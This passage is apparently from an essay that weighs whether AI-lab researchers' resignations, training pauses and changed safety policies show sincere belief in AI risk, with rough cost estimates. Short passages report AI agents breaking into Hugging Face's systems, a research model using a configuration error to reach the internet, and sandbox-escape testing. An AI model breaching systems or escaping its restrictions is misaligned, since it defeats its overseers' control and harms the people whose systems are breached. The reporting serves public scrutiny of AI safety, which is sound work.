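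Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end, but his refusal is still strong evidence of belief, because he thought he might lose them when he refused. If he thought the odds were even, he was accepting an expected loss of $850,000 out of a family net worth of about $2 million.

### Leaving for a rival and leaving the field

Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion at the time and at $965 billion two years later. New shares issued in between diluted everyone's stake, but the move probably made him richer than staying would have. He couldn't have known that, and his departure is good evidence of what he thought of OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of how much money he would give up for safety.

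John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him to Anthropic that August to focus on alignment, then left after about six months, as Reuters reported in *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025). He then joined Thinking Machines Lab, whose main promise wasn't safety.

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. When he resigned that September, he said he was leaving the industry altogether. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview with *Scoop* (Mills, 2026).

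Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested. If his stock vested evenly over four years, an eighth would have vested at six months. Coxon's own grant isn't public, but a colleague with the same fears and a $4 million grant on the same schedule could have waited those two months, collected $500,000 and then resigned with the same warning.

He still holds OpenAI shares and probably isn't poor. If he received OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million a year, he would have earned about $4 million in stock during his two years and eight months there. But those shares don't give him a financial motive for his warnings. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and suggested that the world may need a temporary ban on improving models, which would hurt OpenAI's value too.

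His posts did gain an audience, with 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Fame can lead to book deals and speaking fees, but a little-known researcher had no reason to count on it.

His sacrifice makes his fear credible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has done anything wrong. He had seen no compromise on safety there, and his complaint was mostly about the future. He told Mills that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping people justify pushing ahead.

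### Why others stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods for weaknesses, replied to Coxon in public that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* adds that he rated the risk from present models as low. He worries more about superintelligence that emerges from AI improving itself.

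Hubinger wrote this ten weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, but he probably wasn't risking his job. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Coxon's decision to leave and Hubinger's decision to stay could both be sensible responses to the same fear, because the two men did different work. Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his departure slowed capability work a little. If Hubinger left, safety work would slow a little instead. But staying also pays well, so we can't tell from Hubinger's choice alone how much the money matters to him.

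Coxon described a different reason for continuing the work among his former colleagues at Anthropic, who applied the race argument to their own careers. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, because each person thinks that stopping would leave frontier AI development to whoever worries least about the risks.

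Many employees have spoken up without leaving. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Some signers work elsewhere, but even if all of them worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, which together employ more than 9,000 people, they would make up at most about 15 percent of the staff. Signing carried little risk, because each name appeared among more than a thousand others and the signers were asking governments to build tools, not asking their employers to stop. Still, those who added comments included Ilya Sutskever and Shengjia Zhao. Meta had recruited Zhao in its 2025 hiring campaign, so taking a job at a company that pays enormous sums evidently doesn't stop someone from worrying about the work.

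Speaking up may be riskier at OpenAI. In early October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He believes it actually fired him for warning for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

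OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it agrees with their recommendations about working with outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three dispute this account and warn that the firings have frightened their former colleagues. Neither side has published the messages that would settle the dispute. Two weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems, so the firings at least didn't silence the evaluators.

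### Beyond the famous cases

A handful of resignations can't show what researchers usually do. In its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the staff it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

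A researcher who cared only about money could easily have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which was growing faster and so had more posts to offer and more room for its shares to rise. Anthropic's supporters could still read these figures as a preference for the more careful company, but DeepMind kept almost as many people, and it reportedly had contracts that barred some British staff from joining a rival for up to a year.

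Refusals of larger offers have the same weakness. In mid-2025 Amodei said that many of his staff had turned down offers from Meta, some without even talking to Mark Zuckerberg. Suppose one of them refused $100 million while holding $10 million of Anthropic stock, priced at the company's last agreed valuation of $61.5 billion. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stock would have been worth up to $157 million before dilution. Nobody could be sure of such a rise in 2025, but employees had better reason than most people to expect one.

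Moves to employers that don't offer shares are better evidence of what people do when belief and interest conflict. Paul Christiano, who helped invent human-feedback training at OpenAI, left in 2021 to start a nonprofit research group, and METR later grew out of it. Jade Leung left OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind, for Britain's AI Security Institute. All three could have earned far more by staying, which counts against the idea that people always choose money. But nobody seems to have counted how many safety researchers make such a move and how many go the other way.

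Any count of departures would also miss the people who never joined. Suppose 1,000 researchers get an offer from a frontier company, and half of them think the work is too dangerous. If 400 of the worried researchers and 50 of the others refuse, 100 worried researchers and 450 unworried ones join. Suppose 5 of the worried ones later resign in public and 15 leave quietly. Newspapers would report 5 people acting on their fears, when 420 had done so. In a survey of the original recruits, only 18 percent would be worried, and readers could wrongly conclude that the job had changed people's minds.

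OpenAI's exit agreements also hid some dissent, because people who signed them couldn't explain why they left. Others stay because quitting is too risky. A foreign researcher on a common American work visa generally has 60 days after leaving a job to find another employer or leave the country.

Ordinary departures get less attention than alarming ones. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, made international headlines when he resigned with a warning that the world was in peril. Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* reports that two other Anthropic researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, announced at about the same time that they were leaving to pursue new ventures, but their departures did not make international headlines.

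### Delayed releases and paused training

Companies face the same test when caution means losing sales or a lead over rivals. Anthropic, for example, delayed the public release of Mythos by four months. In April, during the delay, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before criminals had anything similar. It committed $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. The free use cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because that figure is the price customers would have paid.

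Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was mostly marketing, or a cover story for having too little compute to serve the public. Pure marketing is unlikely, because the partners included Google, Microsoft and Apple, which could test the model themselves and had no reason to protect Anthropic's reputation. The compute shortage is a better objection. Anthropic was already short of chips, so it could use the ones that would have run Mythos to earn money from older models. By delaying, it lost some of its lead and the difference between what Mythos and the older models would have earned, but not all of Mythos's sales.

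In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It did so after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber danger in its safety policy. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing bill of the activity it covers.

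OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training came at a bad time for its business. Its revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it trailed Anthropic, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). The article also reports suspicions that companies might start using safety as an excuse when training runs go badly, which outsiders couldn't easily detect.

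Even a company that cared nothing about extinction would have good reason to stop and fix its systems after hacking another company, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. In terms of the inequality, *g* was large, so the pause is weak evidence of sincere caution rather than self-protection. The pause also didn't delay Astra for long. By 11 September OpenAI had launched the model, and people were using it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

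Later that month a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had also fixed other flaws they had reported, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

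That summer, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also accidentally breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What did Anthropic's six-week delay cost?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident prompted the decision, which makes it better evidence of belief than OpenAI's pauses, if the delay was expensive.

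Anthropic hasn't published the cost, but we can estimate it roughly. The company took in $16.8 billion between July and September, or about $1.29 billion a week. Suppose the new model would raise sales by 20 percent, and that starting six weeks late means releasing it six weeks late. The lost sales would be

*6 × $1.29 billion × 0.20 ≈ $1.55 billion*

If serving customers would have used half of that, the lost profit is about $775 million, or nearly 5 percent of one quarter's revenue. If the model would have raised sales by 45 percent, the same rate at which revenue grew from the second quarter to the third, the lost sales would be about $3.5 billion. The loss could be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there, or close to nothing if research during the six weeks makes the eventual model better.

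Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 percent, on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has roughly 17.5 billion shares, so the rise added about $250 billion to the company's value and about $3.6 billion to Amodei's stake.

But we can't infer from the rise in Anthropic's share price what the delay was worth to investors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of Anthropic, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. Anthropic had also disclosed in its October share filing that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, so investors who read the filing knew about the delay before they bought.

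Anthropic's loss from the delay also doesn't measure the benefit to everyone else. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, used the project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the median result is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic continues other research during the delay.

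Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it wouldn't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. Keeping to the rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

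These forecasts model something that has never happened, and the AI Futures Project campaigns for a much longer, international pause. Its estimate also measures only time. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to protect its model from theft and improve its alignment, and it could do both without delaying dangerous capabilities. But the estimate is evidence against calling the delay a substantial slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Amodei was offering to slow down to about 85.

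### The founders' pledge

At the closing price on 30 November, Amodei's stake in Anthropic was worth about $26 billion. Keeping the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares would cost him about $21 billion and leave him with $5 billion. Kokotajlo had far less money at stake, but losing his shares would have left his family with about $300,000.

The pledge weakens only one explanation of the founders' behaviour, that they want the money for themselves. A founder who gives shares to causes he favours still gains from the company's growth, because he has more to give. A pledge also isn't a sacrifice until the founder pays it, and Greg Brockman never paid the one he made to OpenAI's nonprofit.

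### Safety policies that changed

Companies have promised to limit what they build, and several of them have later weakened the promise or missed a deadline.

| Company | Earlier promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2018, not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Dropped the promise in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | In 2023, not to release a model while its safeguards left the risk high | Said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
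| xAI | To publish a finished safety framework by May 2025 | Published it in August 2025 |
| Anthropic | In 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models | Dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026 |

Anthropic's change was the most important, because its policy had been a model for other companies. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone.

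Anthropic's 2023 promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what rivals did. The company kept it while models were too weak for it to restrict them much, and dropped it when it was about to become a serious restriction. A company can have good reasons to revise a policy, though, and the early policies contained guesses that turned out to be wrong. Kaplan's reasoning is also consistent with what the founders had always said about the race. OpenAI also revised its policy to let itself follow a less careful competitor, but said it would do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

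Anthropic dropped its promise in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms and was holding back Mythos. Its record suggests that it gives way to money sometimes, but not always. Similarly, thezvi wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He added that it's sometimes hard to tell when outside pressure has forced it to act.

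The November delay fits the revised policy well, since Anthropic was one of the two leading companies and said it was worried. But nobody outside the company could check the original start date. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to begin, and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. METR's staff at Anthropic could check both if the company gave them its training schedule and let them publish the date pretraining starts.
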